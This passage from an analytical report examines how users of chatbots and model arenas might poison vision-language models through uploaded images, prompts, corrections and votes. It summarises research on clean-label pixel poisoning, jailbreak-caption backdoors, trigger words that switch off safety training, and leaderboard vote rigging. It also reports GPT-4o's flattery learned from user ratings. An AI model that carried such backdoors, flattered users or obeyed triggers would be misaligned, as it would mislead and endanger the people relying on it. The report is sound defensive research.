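| Identifying objects, places or people | 9 | 36% |

On 1,000 conversations, the small model recognised only 77% of the text-reading requests that a larger Gemini model found, so these figures probably underestimate how common text is.

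Direct chats contain more homework, code and diagrams than battles do, and fewer requests for captions, jokes and stories. Chou and colleagues speculate that people used direct chat to get free help from expensive models. If so, direct chats are probably more similar than battles to the logs of ChatGPT or Gemini, whose users mostly want a task done and have no second model to compare.

Users judged both answers bad in about 19% of battles overall, 31% of those about homework, and 11% of those about captions. A developer who wanted to train on these failures would have to relabel them, because neither logged answer is worth imitating.

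VisionArena also has gaps, which its researchers say include medical questions, maps and other geographical uses, and help for people with poor sight. They also removed images showing faces, which must have excluded many ordinary photos of family and friends. The logs of a mass-market chatbot probably contain far more of all these.

This unevenness affects how easy the data is to poison. An attacker who wants a model to misread text would have to compete with very many genuine examples, while a few hundred malicious pictures of skin conditions might outnumber the genuine ones in a collection like this. But a developer who looked at the medical pictures separately would find it easier to notice something odd in a small group.

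### A single source can make up a whole topic

The twenty largest topics together cover about 39% of the 50,000 conversations sampled, a total calculated from the percentages in the supplement by Chou and colleagues. Each topic makes up at least 1.2% of the sample, or about 600 conversations. Most are broad, but an exception is "BitBull Digital Financial Platform".

Because the financial platform is little known, the hundreds of pictures of it probably came from one person or a few people working together. They may have had an innocent reason, such as testing which model could best describe or rebuild the company's web pages. GPT-4o named this group of pictures, so it may also contain pages from other companies. Still, the group is the closest evidence in the public data that one source can put several hundred related conversations into a collection without the cleaning removing them.

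WildVision, a similar collection from earlier in 2024, shows the same pattern more strongly. Its largest topics include identifying rice leaf disease, assembling shock absorbers and describing a cartoon dog in detail. Chou and colleagues found many duplicate prompts in these topics. Only 33% of the images in WildVision's chats are unique, about half the figure for VisionArena.

Developers can easily remove exact duplicates, and most would. Related pictures that are not identical are harder to filter, because a company uploading 600 different screenshots for a legitimate reason looks much like an attacker doing the same.

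### The case for training on this data

VisionArena also provides the best public argument for using such images, a comparison with LLaVA's data. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta with 11 billion parameters, one on each dataset for three passes. As in the original LLaVA work, they froze the image encoder. The last column of the table shows Meta's own fine-tuned version, which was trained on more than three million examples.

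| Benchmark | LLaVA data, 100,000 | VisionArena data, 100,000 | Meta's version, over 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1,067.6 | 1,437.0 | 1,421.7 |
| MME, reasoning | 262.1 | 345.4 | 327.5 |
| HallusionBench | 38.7 | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| MMMU | 27.9 | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12 | 27 | 28 |
| WildVision-Bench | 10.4 | 56.9 | 47.2 |

The VisionArena copy beat the LLaVA copy on every test. It also beat Meta's version on three of the six rows, using about a thirtieth as many examples. The abstract reports a gain of 17 points on MMMU, but the scores in the table differ by 15.1, which is still large. The 47 questions that matched MMMU make up 0.4% of that benchmark, so they cannot explain the gain.

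The 46-point gain on WildVision-Bench is weaker evidence of real improvement than the gains on MMMU and MME. The benchmark's questions come from another arena, so the copy trained on VisionArena was trained on similar requests. A GPT-4o model also grades the answers, and GPT-4o wrote some of the replies in the VisionArena training data, so learning to write like GPT-4o may have raised the copy's score. The gains on MMMU and MME may also owe much to the stronger models that wrote the arena replies.

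How the researchers chose the 100,000 conversations is the most important detail for anyone worried about poisoning. They took them from chats with the 16 best-performing models and trained on those models' replies without relabeling anything. This is a sensible way to get good answers with little work, but it selects conversations by which model replied, so it does not exclude hostile uploads that a strong model answered.

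### WildVision and the text collections

*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that worked much like Chatbot Arena. It offered more than 20 models, let users chat about uploaded images over several rounds, and asked them to vote and optionally give reasons. It collected 8,076 votes in 102 days and had over 20,000 conversations when the paper was written. By the time Chou and colleagues compared the two collections, WildVision had released about 45,000 chats and 10,000 battles.

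WildVision has a somewhat different mix of images, most commonly about entertainment (mostly games, films and television), followed by city scenes, specialist subjects and people. VisionArena's face removal would have excluded much of that last group. The content of a collection seems to depend a good deal on who visits the site and how its owners clean the data, so neither collection is a safe guide to the exact mix in a commercial service's logs.

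Most of the cleaning that Lu and colleagues describe was for a 500-question benchmark. They ran a detector for sexual images, removed duplicate images and sampled the rest for variety. Experts annotated 50 further questions by hand for a hidden test set. The researchers mention that people can attack vision-language models by manipulating both text and images, but their cleaning steps for the benchmark do not include a check for manipulated images.

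That is understandable for a test set, but it becomes a problem when somebody trains on the full collection, which Lu and colleagues said they would release to help others develop models.

Both projects followed earlier collections of text conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models, and WildChat is similar in size. Chou and colleagues describe both collections as highly influential. Neither contains images, which makes their privacy problems simpler, because software can find a name or phone number in text more reliably than a face reflected in a mirror. Text is also easier to inspect for hostile content, because a reader sees the same words the model receives but would not see some changes made to an image.

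When LMSYS (2023), the group behind Chatbot Arena, released an earlier set of text conversations, it made the people who use the data responsible for using it appropriately and lawfully, and asked them to report any problems. These terms are common and reasonable for free research data, but a developer who downloads such a collection should not assume that its publishers have checked it for security.

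Arena now says in its *FAQ* that it shares part of its data with researchers, including prompts, votes and the models compared, but does not release full conversation logs "for privacy and methodological reasons". VisionArena did include full conversations, so if Arena keeps to this policy, outsiders will have less to examine than in 2024, even if developers continue to receive the data.

### How arena data reaches developers

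Developers can get arena data by downloading a public collection such as VisionArena. They also receive requests directly, because the site has to send a user's picture to the company whose model will answer. Arena can later give developers collected conversations and votes.

Under Arena's current *Terms of Use Agreement* (February 2026), users grant the company a permanent licence to their content, and the companies that provide the models may use that content to develop and improve their products. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (December 2025) explicitly counts images and votes as user content and permits Arena to give them to model developers "for their use in evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". These clauses do not mention training, but it is hard to read "developing" an AI model as excluding it.

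Arena promises in its FAQ to de-identify data before sharing it with developers working to improve their models. Its privacy policy is less restrictive and lets Arena share user content together with "other personal information". The promise may cover only the collections that Arena prepares later, not live requests, which a model has to receive more or less as the user wrote them. Either way, a poisoned image would reach the developer intact.

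A user's ChatGPT settings probably do not apply to photos uploaded to Arena. Someone who has turned off training in ChatGPT and then sends the same photo to an OpenAI model through Arena has accepted different terms.

Arena's terms let it ban a hostile uploader it has caught, but they do little to help it catch one. Users may have only one account, and they may not register under a false identity, upload content intended to mislead, or submit votes in bad faith. However, the terms also cover visitors who never register, and Arena may screen content but is not required to.

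Developers have a strong reason to use the data, because it can improve their position on Arena's leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this with text models. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They consider this a conservative estimate because some developers also have large amounts of private data from requests sent to their own models.

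The result shows that training on arena data makes a model better at arena prompts. It is weaker evidence of general improvement, and Singh and colleagues warn that developers may be tuning models to the leaderboard. A commercial developer might still want the data, because a high rank attracts attention and the prompts resemble at least some paying customers' requests.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how much of the data each developer receives, using records of two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025. They assigned each developer a share of the prompts according to how often its models appeared. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google about 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A developer could increase its share by testing more versions, and Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to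 Llama 4's release.

These are estimates of how many prompts each company's models answered, and they do not establish that OpenAI, Google or Meta trained on any of those prompts. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. That gives them an interest in concluding that the site favours larger companies, though this matters less for the training experiment.

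No comparable experiment measures how adding more arena images to the training data changes a vision-language model's rank. The closest result is from fine-tuning on VisionArena, where the largest gain was also on a test made from arena requests. The same incentive probably applies to images, so at least some developers of vision-language models likely train on pictures from arena visitors.

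## What can a hostile uploader control?

A person who sends a picture to a chatbot controls the picture, the request, any later messages and the rating. The model writes the reply, and the developer decides whether to train on the conversation, whether to replace the reply and what other data to use.

These limits make an attack harder but do not rule it out. In experiments with small text models, attackers who could only write prompts and vote on replies got a model to choose false statements in multiple-choice tests. Attacks with altered images have also worked in laboratory experiments, but the researchers gave the attacker more control than a chatbot user has.

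### Nobody checks who is uploading

Uploaders are unvetted when the developer knows almost nothing about their identity or motives. Consumer chatbots offer free accounts, and one person can open several with different email addresses. Chatbot Arena did not require visitors to register when it collected the images in VisionArena. Users accept terms of use but sign no contract to supply accurate data, and nobody tests whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

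Paid annotators face more checks than uploaders do, and an employer can dismiss them. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how crowdsourcing platforms give workers questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each worker. Such checks are probably better at finding careless annotators than hostile ones, because a hostile annotator can answer the test questions correctly and lie only about one topic.

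An annotator may also have more control over each example than a chatbot user does. OpenAI's contractors wrote whole answers for InstructGPT. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses a preference dataset from Anthropic in which the same annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two replies.

People who publish images on the open web do not need an account with the developer. They choose both the image and its caption, so they supply a complete image-text pair if a developer's crawler collects the page. But they cannot rate the model's responses, and their image may be one of billions in the training data.

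The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between developers.

| Part of the training example | Chatbot or arena user | Paid annotator | Web publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Chooses them | Sometimes chooses them | Chooses them |
| Prompt | Writes it | Often writes it | Writes only a caption |
| Later messages | Writes them | Sometimes writes them | None |
| Answer | Can influence the model's reply | Sometimes writes it | None, apart from the caption |
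| Rating | Chooses it | Chooses it | None |
| Selection for training | Little influence | Likely, since the developer paid for the work | Little influence |
| Relabelling | No control | No control | No control |
| Surrounding data | No control | No control | No control |

### How the limits weaken an attack

An attacker's biggest obstacle is that the model writes the reply. Suppose an attacker wants a model to misread a receipt for 46.80 as 48.60. If the model reads the receipt correctly and the developer trains on the log, the example reinforces the correct reading.

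The attacker can regain some influence by writing a correction. If they reply "No, it says 48.60", an overly polite model may apologise and repeat the wrong number, which puts the attacker's answer in the model's reply. The attacker can then mark that reply as good with a thumbs-up. Developers have a reason to look for corrections because honest users write them too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts users' follow-up messages into several kinds of feedback, including messages that point out a mistake and correct it. It also reports a logged conversation in which a real user gave positive feedback after getting the model to break its safety rules, so developers cannot assume that praise marks a good reply.

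Selecting only some uploads for training slows an attack, even if a rating somewhat improves an upload's odds of being chosen. If a developer keeps one eligible upload in a thousand at random, an attacker who wants 100 examples in the training set has to send about 100,000. Ten accounts that each send 100 pictures a day would need 100 days, and somebody may notice them by then.

Relabelling defeats the receipt attack, because the new answer will be 46.80. It is less effective against an attacker whose examples are already labelled correctly. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned text models with such examples, and argue that the examples would still work if the developer supplied its own labels. Their attack depends on the choice of texts. An uploader could try the same with photos by asking "Is this screen cracked?" about hundreds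 of undamaged phones of one brand. The correct answer would always be "no", and the model might learn to associate the brand with undamaged screens.

Whether relabelling helps against invisible pixel changes probably depends on whether a person or a model does it. A person would label the altered receipt from the earlier example "café A", which is what the attacker wants. A model with the same encoder as the target would probably label it "café B", which is wrong for the picture but matches the encoder's vectors. The example would then no longer teach the target to confuse the two cafés. This is reasoning from how the attack works, not an experimental result.

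Other training data can also weaken a poison after the model has learned it. Duan and colleagues first poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. They then trained it further with a clean reward model on varied joker prompts, and the effect gradually faded. But this training covered the same topic as the poison, and a developer who doesn't know about a trigger has no reason to train on it.

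### Can votes insert a false claim?

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) ran a text-only test of an attacker who has only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker writes prompts that leave the model roughly undecided between a true statement and a false one. The model writes every reply, and the attacker gives a thumbs-up when the false statement appears and a thumbs-down when the true one does.

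The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. They mostly used KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes without a separate reward model. In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 examples were hostile, and many of the false claims were about an invented animal called a wag.

Before training, the model chose the false statement about the invented subjects in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker also included the question that users would later ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

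The researchers also let the attacker insert false answers directly, which shows how much weaker the attack is when the model writes the replies. With direct insertion, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. With votes alone, the effect on open-ended answers disappeared for invented subjects and false financial news in all smaller tests, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were hostile. It reached 16% in a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000.

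This weakens the main result considerably, because people usually ask a chatbot "What is a wag?" without offering it two answers to choose from. Computer code was an exception. After an attack with 200 hostile examples, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If that also holds for images, it would be easier for an attacker to make a model approve doubtful expenses than to teach it that a fictitious restaurant exists.

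The result also depends on the training method. With DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the paper reports about 11% for the multiple-choice test and 5% for open-ended answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those with KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

The same prompts made GPT-5 produce the false statement 43% of the time, so an attacker could also get stronger models to produce false statements to upvote. But the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the votes, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

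### A reward model is easier to poison than the final model

Rando and Tramèr studied a malicious annotator who wants a secret word to switch off a model's safety training. The attacker adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The researchers simulated this by altering part of Anthropic's dataset and training text-only Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

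Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher in about 73% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the training comparisons (212) were hostile, that share fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger and stayed at about 74% for prompts without it. With 4% hostile comparisons, it was about 30% for prompts with the trigger.

The chat model was harder to corrupt. It learned to obey the trigger reliably only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were hostile. During reinforcement learning, the attacker does not choose the replies or their scores. Rando and Tramèr say 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. An attack limited to one harmful topic, murder, worked at 3% but generalised poorly to other topics.

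The experimental setup helped the attacker because it had no quality checks and because it reused the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, which meant the chat model was trained on prompts that contained the trigger. Drawing fresh prompts for that stage would probably make the attack harder. A chatbot user, whose data must also be selected for training, seems unlikely to be able to supply 5% of all preference data, but might be able to supply that share of the preference data on one narrow subject.

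### Attacks that use images

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked preference training for vision-language models by changing only the pixels. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Every poisoned example had a correct preferred answer and a wrong rejected one, so a person checking it would find nothing to correct. They used DPO on four open models with one to eight billion parameters, and aimed to make each model mistake Trump for Biden, a red car for a blue one, or a red traffic light for a green one.

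An image's pixels partly determine the direction in which training on it moves a model's weights. Jian and Yang adjusted the pixels so that learning the right answer for one picture, such as "green" for a green light, would also push the model towards the wrong answer for another, such as "green" for a red light. The table shows how often the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave the attacker's answer on unaltered test pictures.

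| Type of attack | Trump as Biden, 2% poisoned | Red car as blue, 5% poisoned | Red light as green, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and Yang's pixel changes | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped preferences, unaltered pictures | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Pixel changes that imitate another picture's encoder vectors | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The pixel changes did about as much damage as openly false preferences, but the technique in the café example, imitating another picture's vectors, hardly worked here. A clean-label attack that succeeds in one kind of training may therefore fail in another.

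An ordinary ChatGPT user could not carry out this attack as tested. Jian and Yang's attacker has the model's weights, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. Jian and Yang report that the poison transfers between models to some extent, which might help an attacker who develops it on an open model. Their attacker also submits complete preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer. A chatbot user who uploads a photo of a green light will usually get only "green", and would have to find a way to make the model also produce the rejected "red".

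Duan and colleagues tested a more limited attacker on models that generate images. In their clean-label attack, the attacker submits two pictures for a prompt, and honest annotators choose the better one. One picture is attractive but has invisible changes that make the image encoder represent it as something else. The annotators should choose it for its quality, which trains the reward model to score the hidden content higher. The known-answer tests and trust scores would not detect this, because the annotators judged the pictures properly.

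When 2% of the training pairs were poisoned, the reward models scored the attacker's content higher in 88% to 100% of test pairs, depending on the goal. One goal was to favour strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The attacker needs to know which image encoder the reward model uses, but developers often use a public one. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the annotation process. They also trained models that draw pictures, not models that answer questions about them.

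Neither study tests the case that would matter most for ChatGPT or Gemini, in which a user with an ordinary account uploads altered pictures, receives the model's own replies and rates them. The closest experiment, by Hillel and colleagues, used only text.

### Vote manipulation in arenas

The two models in an arena battle are anonymous, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that an attacker can often identify them. Simple features, such as which words a reply contains, were enough to identify a target model's replies with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. An attacker could then vote for the target whenever it appeared.

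In a simulation using past votes from Chatbot Arena, an attacker needed 696 hostile votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. The attacker also had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and about 206,000 in the second, because the target model appears in only a few battles.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of this waste by voting in every battle. The arena calculates all ratings together, so if the target is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B helps the target by lowering B's score. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Among so many honest votes, the rigged ones barely change the scores, but neighbouring models are often so close that a tiny change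 can reverse their order.

Both groups reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in 2024 and ran their attacks only on simulated copies. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding a login. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

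*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers arenas that compare generated pictures. The researchers correctly identified which of 22 models had made a picture in 91% of cases, without needing to choose the prompt or train a classifier. They did not simulate rigged votes. Arenas for vision-language models show text replies to uploaded pictures, so Huang and colleagues' word-based method would probably work there too, although they tested it only on replies to text prompts.

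Changing a leaderboard may affect which model people use, but it doesn't by itself change any model's weights. However, arenas can pass votes to developers as preference data, so votes could also be used to poison a model. An attacker doesn't need to identify the models to do this, because they can vote for whichever reply contains the false claim they want the model to learn.

### GPT-4o learned to flatter from ordinary users

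Ratings can also damage a model when nobody intends harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and explained the problem in two posts, in April and May.

According to the May post, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

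This is the best public evidence that ratings from ordinary accounts have influenced a deployed commercial model. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could do the same deliberately. A very large number of people supplied the ratings, and OpenAI gave those ratings a new role in training. OpenAI also did not single out ratings of replies about images in its explanation.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a public chatbot, reports a similar problem. Users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides were exchanging pleasantries, so a model trained to predict those ratings learned to reward flattery. It could also predict ratings well by recognising the type of task, because users rated some tasks more generously than others. An attacker who gives a thumbs-up to every reply about a receipt with a green star would exploit the same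 shortcut. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using predicted ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs or reduce their control over their own decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. Training on such ratings without correction could reward replies that users like at the time but that serve them badly.

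### Do honest users outvote attackers?

Averaging many users' ratings removes mistakes that differ from person to person but preserves a preference for flattery that many people share, as GPT-4o showed. This is one weakness in the common argument that honest users' ratings will drown out a poisoning attack because honest users vastly outnumber hostile ones.

Against deliberate attackers, the argument works well for common subjects and badly for rare ones. Suppose a share h of the votes on some subject is hostile and always favours the wrong answer, while honest users choose the right answer with probability a. The right answer then receives a share

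q = (1 − h) × a

of the votes. A reward model that fits these votes gives the right answer a lead of ln(q / (1 − q)) points over the wrong one. If q is below one half, the lead is negative and the reward model prefers the wrong answer. The table uses 100 hostile votes and assumes that honest users are right 90% of the time.

| Subject | Honest votes | Hostile votes | Share for the right answer | Lead of the right answer |
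|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 9,900 | 100 | 89.1% | 2.1 |
| A rare skin condition | 200 | 100 | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| Receipts with a green star | 5 | 100 | 4.3% | −3.1 |

For ordinary receipts, the attack barely changes the lead, which would have been 2.2 without it. For receipts with the star, almost all the examples come from the attacker, who wins easily. In general, to win, the attacker needs a share of more than 1 − 1/(2a), which is 44% here.

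The threshold is lower when honest users are less reliable. VisionArena's voters agreed with experts 72% of the time. If honest users were right at that rate, the threshold would be about 31%, and 100 hostile votes would be enough to reverse the result for the skin condition.

The calculation treats each subject separately, but real reward models do not. What a model learns from thousands of ordinary receipts should also affect how it scores a receipt with a star, which helps the honest users. That protection was not enough in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The 212 hostile comparisons made up only 0.5% of the data, but no others contained the trigger, and the reward model's rankings reversed when the trigger appeared.

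Hillel and colleagues similarly found that adding honest data did not remove the effect of poisoning. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the trained model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. They suggest that the ordinary examples did little to counteract the hostile ones because the ordinary examples covered other subjects. More honest users would help only if some of them asked about the subject the hostile examples targeted.

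*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) is a theoretical study of learning when an attacker can change a fixed fraction of the preference data in any way. Its first algorithm assumes uniform coverage, roughly that the data represents all the relevant situations well. Honest users have no reason to include a secret trigger in their data, so an attack that uses one breaks this assumption.

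Users can also distort the average without wanting to sabotage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses earlier work showing that standard methods combine preferences in much the same way as a Borda count, a voting system in which each option earns points for every option ranked below it. Voters can gain under this system by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they think it deserves. An annotator with firm political views might do this to push a model's answers toward those views, probably without thinking of it as an attack.

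## How many poisoned images would be enough?

In most laboratory experiments on open vision-language models, between 50 and a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to make a model misread one kind of picture. For one very narrow goal, a single example was enough. These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of examples that LLaVA's developers used for fine-tuning.

However, the researchers put their poisoned images straight into the training data, and most also controlled the answers. A chatbot user can do neither. If a developer trained on one upload in a hundred and its filters passed 80% of the poisoned images, the user would have to upload about 12,500 to get 100 into training. Even then, the chatbot's own replies might make those images harmless.

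### Fifty pictures of a fuel light

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the clean-label method from the café example. One goal was to make a model mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light. The poisoned pictures showed a low-fuel light and were correctly described, but the encoder turned them into vectors similar to those of a check-engine light. A model trained on these pictures learns to write about fuel when it receives the vectors of a check-engine light.

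The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 in a single pass over 3,500 clean pairs of images and descriptions, plus between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. They then showed the model 200 new, unaltered pictures and counted the answers that named the attacker's object but not the real one.

The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data. With 50 pairs, the model mistook the engine light for a fuel light in over 80% of the test pictures and, in a separate test, mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden in over 95%. The model's scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the attack. The attack also worked on MiniGPT-v2, another open model, where it succeeded more than 50% of the time with about 50 poisoned pairs.

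The researchers also wanted the model to express two opinions, that burgers and fries are healthy and that playing video games is good for children's physical health. The video game result is hard to interpret because the unpoisoned model already gave that answer for about half of the test pictures. Human raters found the poisoned models' replies coherent, so the writing would probably not make a user suspicious.

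The attacker in this experiment needs a copy of the target's image encoder but not the rest of the model. This is realistic for open models, many of which use public encoders. An attacker targeting a closed model would have to prepare the poisoned images on another model and hope that they still worked. Xu and colleagues tested this by preparing poisoned images on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and training LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack became weaker, but in nearly every case it still improved as they added more poisoned images. All three are small open models from 2023, so it is unclear whether the attack would transfer to a current commercial model.

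### One picture as a key

The experiment with the fewest poisoned images is in *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make a picture switch off a model's refusals. In a training set of 9,198 captioned images, the researchers replaced the captions of 1, 5, 9 or 92 with a jailbreak prompt, a text known to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. They left the pictures unchanged. After training, the attacker shows the model one of those pictures and asks for a description. The model responds with the jailbreak prompt, and the attacker then asks a harmful question.

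The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-3.5. Without poisoning, the ordinary model did so 21.6% of the time.

| Poisoned images | First jailbreak prompt | Second jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 92 (1% of the set) | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.0% |

So a single image was enough with the first prompt, while the second barely worked even with 92. These percentages are also rough, because they changed when the researchers had Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, judge the same replies. The first prompt's success rate fell to 44.6% with 92 images and rose to 80.0% with one. It seems safe to conclude that the attack can work with very few images, but not that 92 work better than one.

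One image can be enough because the attacker later reuses exactly the same picture, so the model only has to memorise which text goes with it. To misread engine lights in general, the model would have to learn something that applies to photos it has never seen, and this experiment gives no evidence that one image could teach it that.

### Newer experiments

In the October 2026 experiments on preference training described earlier, Jian and Yang poisoned 2% or 5% of the data. Their clean set held 12,283 preference pairs, so 2% was about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% about 614. They may have used fewer pictures than pairs, because they started from fewer than 280 pictures for each goal and allowed several pairs to share one.

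They also chose the most promising poisons from over a thousand candidates. When they chose at random from the same candidates instead, success at making the model call a red light green fell only from 98.0% to 91.8%, and success at the other two goals fell by 6 or 7 points. An attacker who can't control which of his pictures the developer selects would therefore lose little of the effect per picture.

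Shadowcast's method barely worked in these experiments, so its figure of 50 pictures may not apply to a developer who uses uploads only as preference data.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker with a different goal, which is to make a model reveal other people's private training data. The attacker chose 100 targets among 200,000 training examples and made 100 poisons for each. Across three open vision-language models, the success rate for extracting the private text rose from between 1% and 7% to 98%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks did not change. This goal may be the more worrying one for uploads, since users' photos and prompts contain many private details. But attacking all 100 targets at once would take 10,000 poisons, which is a lot.

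*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) presents a "programmable" backdoor for LLaVA-1.6 and tests it with triggers and target answers that did not appear in the poisoned data. If such a backdoor works reliably, an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set once, then carry out many attacks with triggers chosen later.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Fifty poisoned images made up 1.4% of the training data in Shadowcast. A developer with a million fine-tuning examples needs to know whether 50 would still be enough, or whether the attacker would need about 1.4% of the data, which is more than 14,000 images.

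Early work did not settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. In 2023, Wan and colleagues trained text models on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks, trying to make them judge negative texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned James Bond. With 100 mislabelled poisons, the models did so 92.8% of the time on tasks they had not trained on. With correctly labelled poisons, the figure was 55.6% for 100 poisons and 77.6% for 400. A model with three billion parameters was more than twice as easy to fool as one with 770 million. But the amount of clean data stayed the same, so the number of poisons and their share rose together.

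Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

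"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what happens with uploads. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

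This evidence comes from text models. Xu and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Jian and Yang each kept the amount of clean data fixed while varying the number of poisoned examples, so their results are consistent with either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data being what matters.

A few results for images suggest that a tiny share of the training data can be enough. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* used 100 poisons per target, or 0.05% of the training examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports a 60% success rate from poisoning 1,000 of 400 million images, or 0.00025%. That attack aimed to make a model misclassify one particular picture, and the model matches images with captions rather than answering questions.

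Whether the text result carries over to images probably depends, as with hostile votes, on how much honest data covers the attacker's subject. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text did not contain, but a developer's data could well include honest photos of engine lights. The 3,500 clean pairs in Shadowcast were general image descriptions and presumably included very few engine lights. If a model were trained on thousands of honest engine-light photos, an attacker would probably need more than 50 poisoned ones.

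Larger models may not be easier to poison with images either. With nine poisoned images and the first jailbreak prompt, Tao and colleagues got harmful answers from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 27.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the smaller one.

### What the researchers gave the attacker

In all of these experiments, the poisons were certain to be in the training data. The table lists the attacker's other advantages over a chatbot user.

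| Experiment | Poisons that worked | Extra powers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 50, with 3,500 clean pairs | Writes the descriptions; has the image encoder or a similar model |
| Tao and colleagues | 1 to 92 among 9,198 images | Replaces the captions |
| Jian and Yang | About 246, with 12,283 clean pairs | Supplies both answers and the preference; has all the model's weights |
| *Loss Landscape Poisoning* | 100 per target, with 200,000 examples | Makes complete training examples |
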